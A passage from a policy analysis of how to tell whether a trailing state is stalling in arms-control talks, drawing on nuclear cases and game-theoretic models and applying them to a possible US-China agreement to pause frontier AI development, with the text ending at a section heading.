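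Researchers have also tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* reports strong support for the direction of the effects he predicted. Unlike governments, which have to guess, laboratory players know the rules and payoffs of their game.

A concession helps distinguish a stalling government from a sincere one only if it sacrifices what the stalling government is waiting for. A deposit in a foreign bank would cost both kinds of trailing state about the same, so it would not help tell them apart. Dismantling a plant would, because a stalling state would lose the weapon it hoped to build, while a sincere one would lose only its insurance against a broken agreement.

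Giving up something ready and useful is a better sign of sincerity than suspending work that has stalled anyway. By this measure, Iran's export of its enriched uranium before sanctions ended in 2016 was better evidence than its first suspension in 2003. But even such a sacrifice is evidence only about the route to a weapon that it closes and the government that makes it, as North Korea's later centrifuge purchases showed.

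Steps that take a long time to undo are also evidence of sincerity, because a stalling government wants to resume work when the talks end. A laggard can restart an idle centrifuge cascade fairly quickly, but it would need much longer to replace a reactor core filled with concrete, as Iran's was at Arak. The leader should compare the time the laggard would need to reverse a step with the time the leader itself needs to respond.

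Access to undeclared sites can expose a trailing state that plans to hide its progress. North Korea was willing to stop a known reactor but put off inspections that could have shown how much plutonium it already had.

A state's behaviour during talks is weaker evidence of its sincerity. American labour law requires employers and unions to bargain in good faith. According to *Words of War*, the rules forbid them to avoid meeting at reasonable times, withhold relevant information, create deadlocks over irrelevant topics or refuse to sign a completed agreement. A foreign ministry could use these rules as a checklist, but no court would enforce them, and a careful delegation could follow them all for years without conceding anything.

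### Why an honest state may refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman explain why an honest state might refuse access, even though refusal looks like stalling. Inspections that let the leader check whether a laggard is cheating may also reveal where to strike. An agreement needs enough transparency to reassure the leader without leaving the laggard too exposed to attack, and sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

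In the earlier bargaining example, an attack was worth 1.5 to the leader and an honest agreement 1.6. Suppose inspections with an even chance of catching a cheat also revealed enough to raise the value of an attack to 1.55. The leader would still prefer the agreement. If more intrusive inspections caught nine cheats in ten but raised the value of an attack to 1.7, the leader would do better to use what it had learned to attack. If even the lighter inspections raised the value of an attack above 1.6, an even chance of catching a cheat would come with a reason to attack.

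Iraq had this problem between 1991 and 2003. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although its president, Saddam Hussein, planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The United States was trying to help his domestic opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors wanted to enter his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work but were also his homes. They also needed access to the Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons programmes and was in charge of his personal security. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger the inspectors' demands posed to the regime. American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

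Coe and Vaynman argue that without this danger Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections, and the 2003 war would not have happened. That is less certain than they suggest, because a government that planned to resume its programmes had something to hide even when it had no weapons. But the American inference was wrong, and a leader who treats every refusal as proof of a secret programme can make the same mistake.

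States may also refuse inspections because they want to hide weakness. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections to verify limits on land and air forces. The Admiralty warned that they might reveal dangerously low stocks of war material, and ministers worried that France would stop trusting Britain's promise of protection. The powers did agree to limit battleships, because these took years to build and spies and newspapers could follow their construction.

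Better-designed inspections can sometimes solve the problem. In the 1980s, during talks on eliminating land-based intermediate-range missiles, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then concluded it could not accept the same intrusion itself. It later proposed inspecting only one missile production plant, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. The Soviet Union also came to see inspections as less dangerous, and the two countries signed a treaty in 1987.

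Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could inspect the trailing state and tell the leading state only whether its rival was complying. Both sides would have to trust the inspectors to keep everything else confidential, which is difficult after an attack, as Iran's accusations against the IAEA show.

A leader can learn whether a laggard is sincere by offering it different inspection methods. If the laggard says that visits to a military base would expose its air defences, the leader can offer a sensor at the gate or inspectors from a neutral country. A laggard that rejects every method, including those that reveal almost nothing beyond whether it is complying, has a much weaker excuse for refusing.

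The timing of such offers may also matter. According to New Books Network (2026), Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that uncertainty caused by unrest or a change of leadership can make arms control possible. But a new government is not always a better partner. Iran's elections in 2005 and 2021 both brought hardliners to power during talks.

### Evidence from wartime talks

Wars provide more data on stalling than weapons programmes do. For *Words of War*, Min recorded the fighting and negotiations on each day of 92 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Of 189 periods of negotiation, 52 brought peace and 137 collapsed. The two sides negotiated on 11 per cent of war-days before 1945 and 28 per cent afterwards.

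Min attributes the increase largely to outside pressure. Third parties brought about 23 per cent of the negotiations in wars before 1945 and 67 per cent in later wars. Compared with when the two sides were not talking, a war was almost twelve times as likely to end the next day if they had arranged the talks themselves, and about three times as likely if third parties had pushed them into talks.

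Min's explanation resembles Kydd's reasoning about costs. A government that proposes talks risks looking weak, so it has reason to hold back unless it badly wants peace. If a mediator insists on a meeting, the government can attend without looking weak, so stalling carries less risk. Talks were also more likely to succeed when one side had clearly been winning in the recent fighting. Min thinks the losing side then has less reason to hope that delay will rescue it.

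In *Words of War*, Min found that the fighting usually shifted in favour of the country that had been attacked after negotiations failed. He compared the sixty days before each failed negotiation with the sixty days after it. Most of the shift came after the first failed round. He thinks the talks gave the attacked country time to mobilise, since it had not chosen when the war would start. The shift disappeared when he repeated the analysis with randomly chosen dates in place of real talks, so the passage of time alone is unlikely to explain it.

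These results do not identify which governments were stalling. Min infers insincerity from the pattern of failed talks and what followed, and he accepts that many of those talks may have been honest attempts at peace. Stalling also does not always work. In the summer of 1974, Greece dragged out ceasefire talks over Cyprus while it prepared for more fighting and sought international sympathy, but Turkey resumed its advance two weeks later.

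In *Words of War*, Min extends his argument to the nuclear talks with Iran and North Korea, but supports this only with examples. His idea that delay helps a side that has not yet mobilised its strength applies directly to a trailing state. His wartime statistics are harder to apply to weapons programmes. Both sides can tell from battles who is winning, but the leading state may not be able to tell how far a secret programme has advanced. In wartime, the advantage of a pause faded after the first round, perhaps because both sides had by then mobilised most of their strength, whereas a weapons programme can keep growing through years of talks.

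His distinction between the two kinds of talks is also less clear in a weapons dispute, because the leader itself often creates the pressure to negotiate. In 2003, for example, Iran invited the European ministers to Tehran under threat of referral to the Security Council. The leader can still use his reasoning by asking what the laggard risked by negotiating. A government that proposes talks unthreatened and despite strong opposition at home gives better evidence of sincerity than one that accepts an invitation the day before a sanctions vote.

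### Programmes built to be traded

In his dissertation, *Proliferation Persuasion*, Volpe (2015) asks why states that can produce bomb material often wait before building a bomb. He accepts that some fear the penalties, have technical problems or lack a clear plan, but argues that others wait because they can use the threat of a bomb to bargain. In the 1960s, for example, Japan pressed the United States to return Okinawa by hinting that it might go nuclear.

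A state that bargains this way has to make both its threat to build a bomb and its promise to stop believable. As its programme advances, the threat becomes more believable and the promise less so. Volpe concludes that a state bargains best just after it acquires enrichment or reprocessing. After that, it has to do more to reassure the other side, and the programme becomes harder to abandon.

The compliance condition supports the same conclusion, because a state that has nearly finished its programme would save little in building costs by stopping. Bas and Coe, by contrast, found that deals become likely again near completion, when the leader can threaten an immediate attack. The two findings are compatible if that threat is strong enough to make up for the state's weaker promise to comply. Volpe himself finds from the Iranian case that an advanced state can still reassure others if it is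 willing to give up a lot at the start for modest rewards.

A state that is holding out for better terms can look as if it is stalling, so the leading state can test it with a specific and fairly generous offer. A state that wants a deal should eventually accept such an offer, or at least propose its own terms.

Volpe counts Libya among the sellers, because in 2003 it gave up its enrichment equipment in return for relief from sanctions. Libya had bought centrifuges and a weapon design from the same Pakistani-led network that supplied Iran, but was still far from a bomb. It approached Britain in March 2003 and then held secret talks with British and American officials. That October Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. In December Libya announced it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and in January 2004 American aircraft flew out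 some of its most sensitive equipment. The United States lifted most of its trade sanctions later that year.

Libya was still importing equipment for its programme in October, about seven months into talks that ended in a settlement, so an observer at the time could reasonably have accused it of stalling. Its later behaviour was much better evidence of its intentions, because it let foreign governments remove equipment it could not easily replace, and did so before it had received most of its reward.

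The invasion of Iraq in March 2003 and the interception of the ship may both have pushed Libya to settle, but Libya had been trying to escape sanctions for years. Its programme was also at an early stage, so it gave up something it was far from having and saved most of the cost of finishing. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korea's government publicly concluded that Libya had been wrong to disarm, and any leader who offers another trailing state the same bargain has to answer that objection.

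### Making delay costly

A leader that cannot tell whether a laggard is stalling can try to make stalling unprofitable. In another invented example, each month of talks brings a laggard progress worth 5 units and interim payments worth 2, while existing sanctions cost it 3, so it gains 4 a month by talking. If the leader obtains a freeze on half the programme, the gain falls to 1.5. If it also withholds the interim payments, the laggard loses 0.5 a month and has no reason to delay.

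A sincere laggard would lose 0.5 a month too, but it can leave. Suppose that leaving would restore its full progress but raise the cost of sanctions to 4, so that it gained 1 a month. If the negotiations took a year, it would lose 6 by staying and gain 12 by leaving, so it would stay only if it expected the agreement to be worth at least 18. If they took four months, the agreement would need to be worth only 6. The leader can keep this laggard in the negotiations by finishing them quickly, or by ensuring that it would lose more by leaving than by staying. If sanctions after a walkout cost 6, for example, it would lose 1 a month by leaving.

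A freeze at the start of talks most directly reduces what a trailing state gains by delaying, if it covers the work that matters. The 1994 freeze in North Korea left the uranium route open, but the interim freeze of 2013 also made Iran dispose of its most dangerous material. Min advises mediators to be cautious about combining ceasefires with talks, because a lull gives armies time to rebuild. His warning applies better to a leading state that suspends sanctions while the trailing state's programme continues. It does not apply to a freeze that stops the build-up itself.

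But the programme is also the laggard's leverage, so even a sincere laggard may fear that once it stops work, the leader will be in no hurry to settle and a freeze meant to last months will last years. It also has to admit inspectors before it knows what it will get in return. The leader can ease these fears by giving the freeze an end date, which both sides can extend, and by asking first for a halt to the most dangerous work. A narrow freeze is easier to accept, but it leaves a stalling laggard more work that it can continue.

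Deadlines limit how long a trailing state can gain from stalling, but they work only if that state believes the leader will act when time runs out. A stalling government can offer a concession on the last day. The leader must then either punish a state that seems to be compromising or grant an extension and weaken the next deadline. Extensions are sometimes right, as they were before the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran.

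A sincere laggard may miss a deadline because its ministries disagree or the inspection rules are hard to write. It may also hide equipment during the talks if it suspects that the leader wants an excuse to attack. Short deadlines for single steps are easier to judge than a single deadline for the whole agreement. A laggard can admit inspectors to a named building within a month even if a treaty would take two years.

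If the leader withholds rewards until the laggard fulfils its commitments, a stalling laggard gets no reward for merely negotiating. In the compliance example, this also lowers the required chance of detection from 0.6 to 0.5, because a cheat no longer collects the reward while it remains undetected. But a sincere laggard must then trust the leader to provide the reward, which is harder after the delays to North Korea's reactors and the American withdrawal from the 2015 deal. Volpe advises Washington to keep providing the promised benefits for as long as an agreement lasts, because a default gives the other side an excuse to cheat.

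The two sides can limit the risk that one delivers and the other does not by dividing the exchange into small steps, or by placing money with a third party that releases it once inspectors confirm delivery. Both methods work better for oil revenue than for diplomatic recognition or a promise not to attack. The leading state can usually restore sanctions faster than the trailing state can rebuild a plant, so equal concessions at each step tend to leave the trailing state more exposed.

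Pressure during talks makes each month of delay more harmful to the side that is stalling. Min recommends threatening penalties large enough to cancel whatever a side could gain by stalling. He thinks sanctions and arms embargoes are usually better for this than military intervention, which can widen a war. His example is the Suez crisis of 1956, when the United States threatened Britain, France and Israel with economic sanctions. His advice comes from his theory, illustrated by this one case, and not from his statistical results.

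Sanctions give a sincere trailing state a reason to settle only if it expects a settlement to end them. If the leading state seems to want the government's collapse, concessions may look like a slower way to lose power. Some forms of pressure also make inspections more dangerous to the trailing state, as Iraq found when the United States sought its disarmament while helping Saddam's opponents. The leading state may get more from sanctions it can lift in stages than from threats to overthrow the government or kill its officials.

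Finally, the leader can continue its own programme during the talks. If it advances as fast as the laggard, delay no longer closes the gap. The Soviet Union had reason to fear this before it settled in 1972. This approach needs no inspectors, and the leader loses no time if the talks fail. It is less effective against a laggard that needs only a fixed capability, such as a few bombs.

But a sincere laggard may see the leader's progress as stalling too, especially if the leader demands that the laggard freeze its own programme. The further the laggard falls behind, the more it could gain from a secret programme and the less it may trust the leader to respect an agreement. It may then ask the leader to stop as well, which brings back the leader's fear that the laggard will catch up in secret. The leader could instead continue only the work that the proposed agreement would allow, though the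 laggard would need some way to check this.

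## What delay is worth to a trailing AI power

A state that wants its first nuclear weapon is working towards a fixed threshold. Iran would need about 28 kilograms of highly enriched uranium for one bomb however many the United States built, so every undisturbed month of enrichment brought it closer. A trailing AI power is trying to catch up with rivals whose models keep improving during negotiations, so delay gives both sides more time to work.

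A trailing state gains from a month of delay only if the leader slows down, the talks hold off pressure that would have slowed the trailing state, or capability below the frontier is enough for its purposes.

### Six months behind

Suppose a trailing state is six months behind the leader and both normally advance at the same speed. If the leader keeps up its pace during talks, the trailing state is still six months behind when they end, however long they last. If the leader halves its pace, the trailing state gains half a month every month and catches up in 12 months. If the leader stops, the trailing state catches up in six.

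Talks can also help a trailing state when the gap stays the same. If a state is six months behind but advancing at the leader's pace, new chip controls that cut its speed by a quarter would leave it nine months behind after a year. Talks that hold off the controls for that year would keep the lag at six months, saving the state three. An observer who looked only at the lag might miss this benefit.

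Some uses of AI require a threshold level of capability. A government might want a system good enough to break into a rival's computer networks. A trailing state that is a year from that level will reach it in a year, however fast the leader advances. But a leader that is six months ahead will get there first and can use those months to repair its networks, which may raise the threshold.

### Why a stopped leader is hard to catch

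In the simple case, the laggard can maintain its speed without help. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, the laggard does its own research and also learns from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion could include anything from reading published papers to theft, and it is fastest when the gap is wide because there is more to learn.

Write a for the speed of the laggard's own research, G for the gap, and f for the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month. The laggard's speed is then

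a + fG

and the time it needs to catch a leader that has stopped is

ln(1 + fG/a) ÷ f

Suppose the gap is six months' progress and the laggard is keeping pace, with a fifth of its speed coming from its own research and the rest from diffusion. Then a is 0.2, f is about 0.13, and the laggard needs 12 months instead of six to catch up with a leader that has stopped. It closes about two-thirds of the gap in the first six months. The last third takes another six months because there is less and less left to copy.

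With the same numbers, a leader that only halved its pace would never lose its lead. The laggard would close the gap to about 2.25 months' progress and no further, because the leader would still advance faster than the laggard could through its own research alone. Talks that only slow the leader may therefore help a laggard that relies heavily on copying much less than the simple case suggests.

Stopping the leader also slows the laggard. In the year the laggard takes to draw level, it makes only six months' progress, whereas it would have made 12 months' progress by following a leader that kept moving. A government that wants a particular capability, and does not much mind who gets it first, would therefore prefer the leader to carry on.

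Nobody has measured how much of a real laggard's progress comes from copying. Gan calculates the share implied by the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time in a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the full model, where research speeds up over time, that share is 81 per cent at the start. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think an American pause might buy only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. That is roughly the delay to expect if the company could keep up its pace with nothing new to copy.

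### Less time to catch a cheat

Gan then considers a pause in which both countries stop improving their models but continue safety research. The gap between them does not change, but both keep installing chips, and in Gan's model compute doubles every six months. A laggard that secretly resumes work late in the pause starts from the same capability as one that resumes early, but with far more computing power.

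If the trailing state cheats on the first day of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch the paused leader. If it waits a year before cheating, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years it needs 5.7. The leader's time to respond shrinks in the same way. An inspection system that takes ten months to discover a secret project would give enough warning if the cheating began at the start of the pause, but not if it began a year later.

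To find out how long such an agreement could last, Gan assigns each country a payoff for every outcome:

- 2.5 if both pause;
- 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other side does not respond in time;
- 1.0 if both race;
- 0.6 if it waits while the other side advances.

A state that cheats gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't find out in time, and 1.0 if it does, because the two then race. If the chance of being found out in time is p, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2p on average. Complying is worth 2.5, so cheating is no better than complying once p reaches about 32 per cent. Inspectors can therefore deter cheating even if they would miss most of it.

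As the window shrinks, inspectors need to detect cheating faster to keep that 32 per cent chance, and faster detection costs more. In the example, monitoring costs each country about 0.86 at the start and 1.46 by month 18. A pause is worth only 1.5 more than a race, so neither country would pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. The cost reaches that limit at month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to about 6.9 months. After that, Gan's two governments would no longer accept an agreement strong enough to deter cheating.

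| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The laggard has as much compute as the leader, but is still six months behind | Never |
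| The agreement makes the laggard match the leader's safety research | 25.5 |

The example applies only up to 31.8 months. A laggard that began cheating later could not catch up before the pause ended, as planned, at 36 months.

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and on control of the technology, so the date of 18.9 months is not a forecast. The direction of the result is easier to believe, because a secret project can catch up faster if compute keeps growing during a pause. A pause that also limited new chips would slow that catch-up.

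The example also assumes that overtaking a paused leader is a victory, but in the calibrated model the laggard's lead would not last long, so cheating would help it only if a temporary lead were useful in itself. If the laggard cheated from the first day and the leader waited out the full 36 months, the leader would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, less than four months after restarting. Once ahead, the laggard would have no one to copy ideas from, and its own research would run at only 13 per cent of the leader's pace.

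A trailing state might sign a pause in good faith and find 18 months later that cheating had become more attractive, even though nothing visible had changed. One that meant to cheat from the start would have reason to comply at first, because waiting would leave its rival less time to respond.

### How far behind China is

Most estimates from 2025 and the first half of 2026 put China several months behind the United States, but they measure different things. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into one index. On that index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind, based on nine tests in five fields. Two of the tests used questions that developers could not have trained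 on. DeepSeek itself estimated a gap of three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

In another comparison, Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been four months behind the best closed ones. This compares types of model rather than countries, although DeepSeek and other Chinese companies publish many of their models as open weights. The average gap was 8 points on the index. Epoch AI says the frontier has recently advanced by 14 points a year, so 8 points is about seven months' progress. This can differ from the four-month lag because a strong new closed model immediately widens the gap in points, while the lag is measured from when closed models first reached the open model's level.

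Stanford University's AI Index measures the gap in performance, and found that the best American model was only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). This does not contradict the other estimates, because a small difference in scores could still take months to close.

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. On a widely used ranking of text models, it placed above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) concluded that the American lead may have collapsed. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that the model had overturned the "conventional wisdom" that China lagged by six to eight months, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model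 reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*.

The results were more mixed than those headlines. On 35 tests that Moonshot itself published, Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 but Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5 on only 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, blog post). A single release on either side can change the comparison within weeks, so July's results are weak evidence about December. All these estimates also leave out models that companies keep for their own use, which may matter most if they are helping to build the next generation.

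### What a stalling government could do with the time

A trailing state that expects limits on AI can buy chips before the limits take effect. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that states might stockpile compute to keep some of it unmonitored after a ban. A hidden stockpile also becomes more useful as methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A secret cluster with a tenth of the necessary compute would therefore be big enough after about two years at the slowest rate, or seven months at the fastest. Limits on research could slow this improvement, but such limits are hard to verify.

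Talks could also help a laggard keep copying the leader. A leading state that hopes for an agreement may hesitate to restrict scientific exchanges or accuse the laggard of theft. In the constant-speed version of Gan's model, with a six-month lag, a 10 per cent cut in either diffusion or the laggard's own research adds about 0.6 months to the time the laggard needs to catch up with a leader that has stopped. On these numbers, a laggard has as much reason to delay tighter security at the leader's companies as to delay chip controls.

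Theft could close the gap much faster than the gradual diffusion in the model. Barnett notes that an AI model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that the largest open models fit in about a terabyte. The nuclear cases have no equivalent. North Korea obtained centrifuge technology from Pakistan, but still had to build a plant and enrich the uranium.

Secret work would be hard to find. States may refuse to let inspectors into military data centres or classified research programmes, whether or not they are hiding anything there. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the few factories that make them instead of relying on finding hidden sites, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many data centres.

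They also judged that most verification methods would need years of development. A sincere government could therefore spend years negotiating over inspections, and a stalling one could use the same excuse. But Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors could start visiting declared data centres and counting chips immediately. A trailing state that refuses even this until better technology is ready looks more like it is stalling, though it may fear that the visits would show an attacker where to strike.

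An agreement's exit terms could also make waiting worthwhile for a trailing state. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends limits for a fixed period. When the period ended, a new organisation, set up at its start, would specify the conditions for developing AI safely. He accepts that if developers expected the limits to lapse, they could spend the period preparing to expand. He suggests four months' notice for emergency withdrawal, about as long as the fastest construction of a leading data centre has taken.

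In choosing a notice period of four months, Finke had in mind a third country that had not signed and was building up its compute. Four months may be too long for a leader that has to keep its own limits until the notice expires. In Gan's example, a laggard gives notice after two years and secretly resumes work the same day. By the time the notice expired, it would be less than two months from catching the leader.

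### Why a laggard might settle

The first reason is fear of losing outright. If the winner of a race would dominate the loser, a state that is well behind might prefer almost any agreement that guarantees it a share. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) shows how this fear depends on the gap between the rivals. In its model, two states compete to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each decides how much effort to devote to safety, and more effort on safety lowers its chances of winning. If the winner has put too little effort into safety, it may cause a disaster that harms both.

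When both states know that they are far apart in capability, the laggard has little hope of winning by cutting back on safety, and the leader can be careful with little risk of losing. When they know that they are close, both cut back on safety. The effect is strongest when even a small advantage decides the race. In that case, the leader's level of safety, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the gap in capability divided by the hostility between the two states. If hostility is 0.9 and the gap is 0.3, the leader takes a two-in-three risk of disaster. At the same level of hostility, it takes no risk if the gap is 0.9 or more.

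This suggests that a state seven months behind would be more willing to settle than one a few weeks behind. But the model contains no negotiations, and a state can give up a race without signing anything. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with countries such as Argentina and Brazil, which could have built nuclear weapons but stayed out of the race, and with the United States, which hurried to launch a satellite after Sputnik. They picked these cases to fit their argument, so the cases do not test it.

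An agreement also has to offer the laggard more than the race would. In Gan's game, a pause preserves each country's expected share of control, so a laggard that expects to lose the race also has less to gain from the pause. Raising the leader's expected share from 50 to 55 per cent makes the laggard more tempted to cheat, and cooperation can no longer be sustained after 10.8 months instead of 18.9. A laggard that fears defeat therefore has more reason to settle only if the leader gives up some of the advantage it expects from winning.

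Talks can reveal how close the two sides are in capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of each side's capabilities usually makes a race safer than secrecy does, except when small advantages are decisive and hostility is high. A laggard that has nearly caught up might therefore refuse inspectors to avoid alarming the leader, even if it wants an agreement. Exaggerating its strength could be just as risky. Khrushchev's boasts about Soviet missiles led the United States to build more of its own.

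The other reason to settle is that the technology endangers both sides. A preventive war or a nuclear accident can also harm both, but Scher and colleagues argue that misaligned superintelligence, whose goals conflict with human interests, could cause human extinction whichever country built it. A trailing state that believed this would gain nothing by catching up in secret. In Gan's illustrative scenario, a full-speed race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. A one-year mutual pause with safety research cuts this to 27 per cent, and a two-year pause cuts it to 7 per cent.

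Those reductions assume that whichever country finishes first removes the danger from the other's programme, for example by intervening to stop it. If the second country continues its programme, the chance of catastrophe after a two-year pause is still 79 per cent. The assumption might not reassure a trailing state, since its programme would probably be the one stopped.

Danger does not always restrain a race. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of risky technology races, finds that a laggard will not use a risky technology before it catches up if the two sides are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable, but that the outcome is different when hostility is high. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), which models competing firms, finds that they hold back when further progress would add to the risk. If the risk is already severe and more progress would hardly change it, they race for longer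 because they have little left to protect.

Fear of a race gives both sides a reason to sign an agreement, but it can also weaken the agreement by making the leader's threat to restart the race hard to believe. Gan's main example uses milder risks than the scenario. With the scenario's 80 per cent risk, a leader that caught the laggard cheating would rather keep waiting than race, so no amount of monitoring would deter the laggard. The threat becomes believable after about six months, once safety research has made a race less deadly. Cooperation can then be sustained from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

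### If AI speeds up AI research

Delay may favour the leader if AI systems take over much of the work of improving AI. In Gan's scenario, capability runs from 0, where AI can automate machine learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. A leader working at full speed needs 15 months to cover the first half of this scale and only three months to cover the second, because better models and more compute speed up research.

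A laggard that followed the same path six months later would start about 0.06 behind on this scale. When the leader reached 1, the laggard would be at about 0.3. It would still be six months behind, but the capability gap would be about twelve times as wide. If the leader could use its advantage to stop the laggard's programme, the laggard would never complete the last six months of the path.

The Council on Foreign Relations suggested in its article on DeepSeek V4 that the American lead might be growing because American companies were using AI to develop their next models. Kimi K3 then appeared to narrow that lead. A few months of releases are too little evidence to distinguish a trend from the timing of individual models.

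If the leader expects this kind of acceleration, it may be the side that stalls. It could discuss principles for two years while its systems improved, and then negotiate from a much stronger position or not at all. A laggard negotiating in good faith would want an early freeze, but so would one that was stalling, because a secret project could catch up with a frozen leader. A laggard's willingness to let inspectors count its chips when the freeze begins would therefore reveal more about its intentions than its proposal for a freeze.

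A trailing state that can steal the leader's best model has less reason to hurry. It could let the leader build an automated researcher and then copy it, which would make the leader's security at least as important as its speed. An agreement would also be harder to enforce by then. Barnett points out that limits on research are easier to check while relatively few people can advance the frontier, because a government that recruited them for a secret project might attract attention. Once AI systems can do that research, inspectors would also have to monitor the chips that run them.

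## What China and the United States have said and done about AI talks

China and the United States have talked about AI since 2024, but neither has agreed to slow its development. China is about eight months behind, according to an American government estimate from this year. The pressure China has most reason to delay is American export controls on advanced chips. Anyone who accuses Beijing of stalling would therefore be claiming that it is using the talks to keep those controls loose while its companies catch up.

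### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI on 14 May 2024, in Geneva. Chris McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, recalls that the Americans sent technical experts to explain the risks they thought both countries shared, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. McGuire ran AI policy towards China at President Biden's National Security Council, so he knows the subject well but is also defending his own side's conduct. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, gives a similar account and concludes that the two delegations had come to discuss different things.

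In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump then returned to the presidency, and the second round of talks never made it onto the agenda, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

The two governments agreed to resume AI talks when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, who leads his country's side, said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as criminals and terrorists. China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement on 19 May but gave no agenda. Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but China had not confirmed that timetable, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously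 optimistic*.

The new talks between China and the United States took about four months to begin. On 3 September, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) still described the Geneva meeting as the last official dialogue. Three weeks later, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the two sides had just held the first of the new talks. It is unclear which side caused the delay.

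Xi visited the White House on 24 September and urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI. It was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents.

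The channel still needs rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. He thought a likely reason for notifying would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, gave the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

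Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Bessent announced the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and not to let AI act autonomously in "major military actions". No written statement from the meeting includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's foreign ministry reported only that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that Washington has not explained whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.

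Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". He did not say what the guardrails would cover or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

| Meeting | What the two sides announced | What it bound them to do |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | An exchange of views on AI risks | Nothing |
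| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | To respect a shared principle, with no agreed way to check |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A new dialogue between governments | To talk, with no published date or agenda |
| Washington, September 2026 | The Super Intelligence Dialogue and an incident channel | To meet by November and set up the channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in major military action, by Bessent's account, and "joint guardrails", by Trump's | Nothing in writing |

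None of these steps limits how either country trains AI, how much compute it acquires or which models its companies release.

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The preparations have been tense. On 30 November the American government warned its companies that new Chinese rules exposed them to prosecution, seizure of assets and bans on leaving the country. A former Trump administration official described the warning as a way to gain leverage over China's control of critical minerals, according to a Reuters report relayed in Mediafax's *Confiscări de active, urmăriri penale și interdicții de călătorie*. China's commerce ministry replied that Washington had a long record of export controls and sanctions, Sky News Arabia reported.

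### Whether the leader should talk at all

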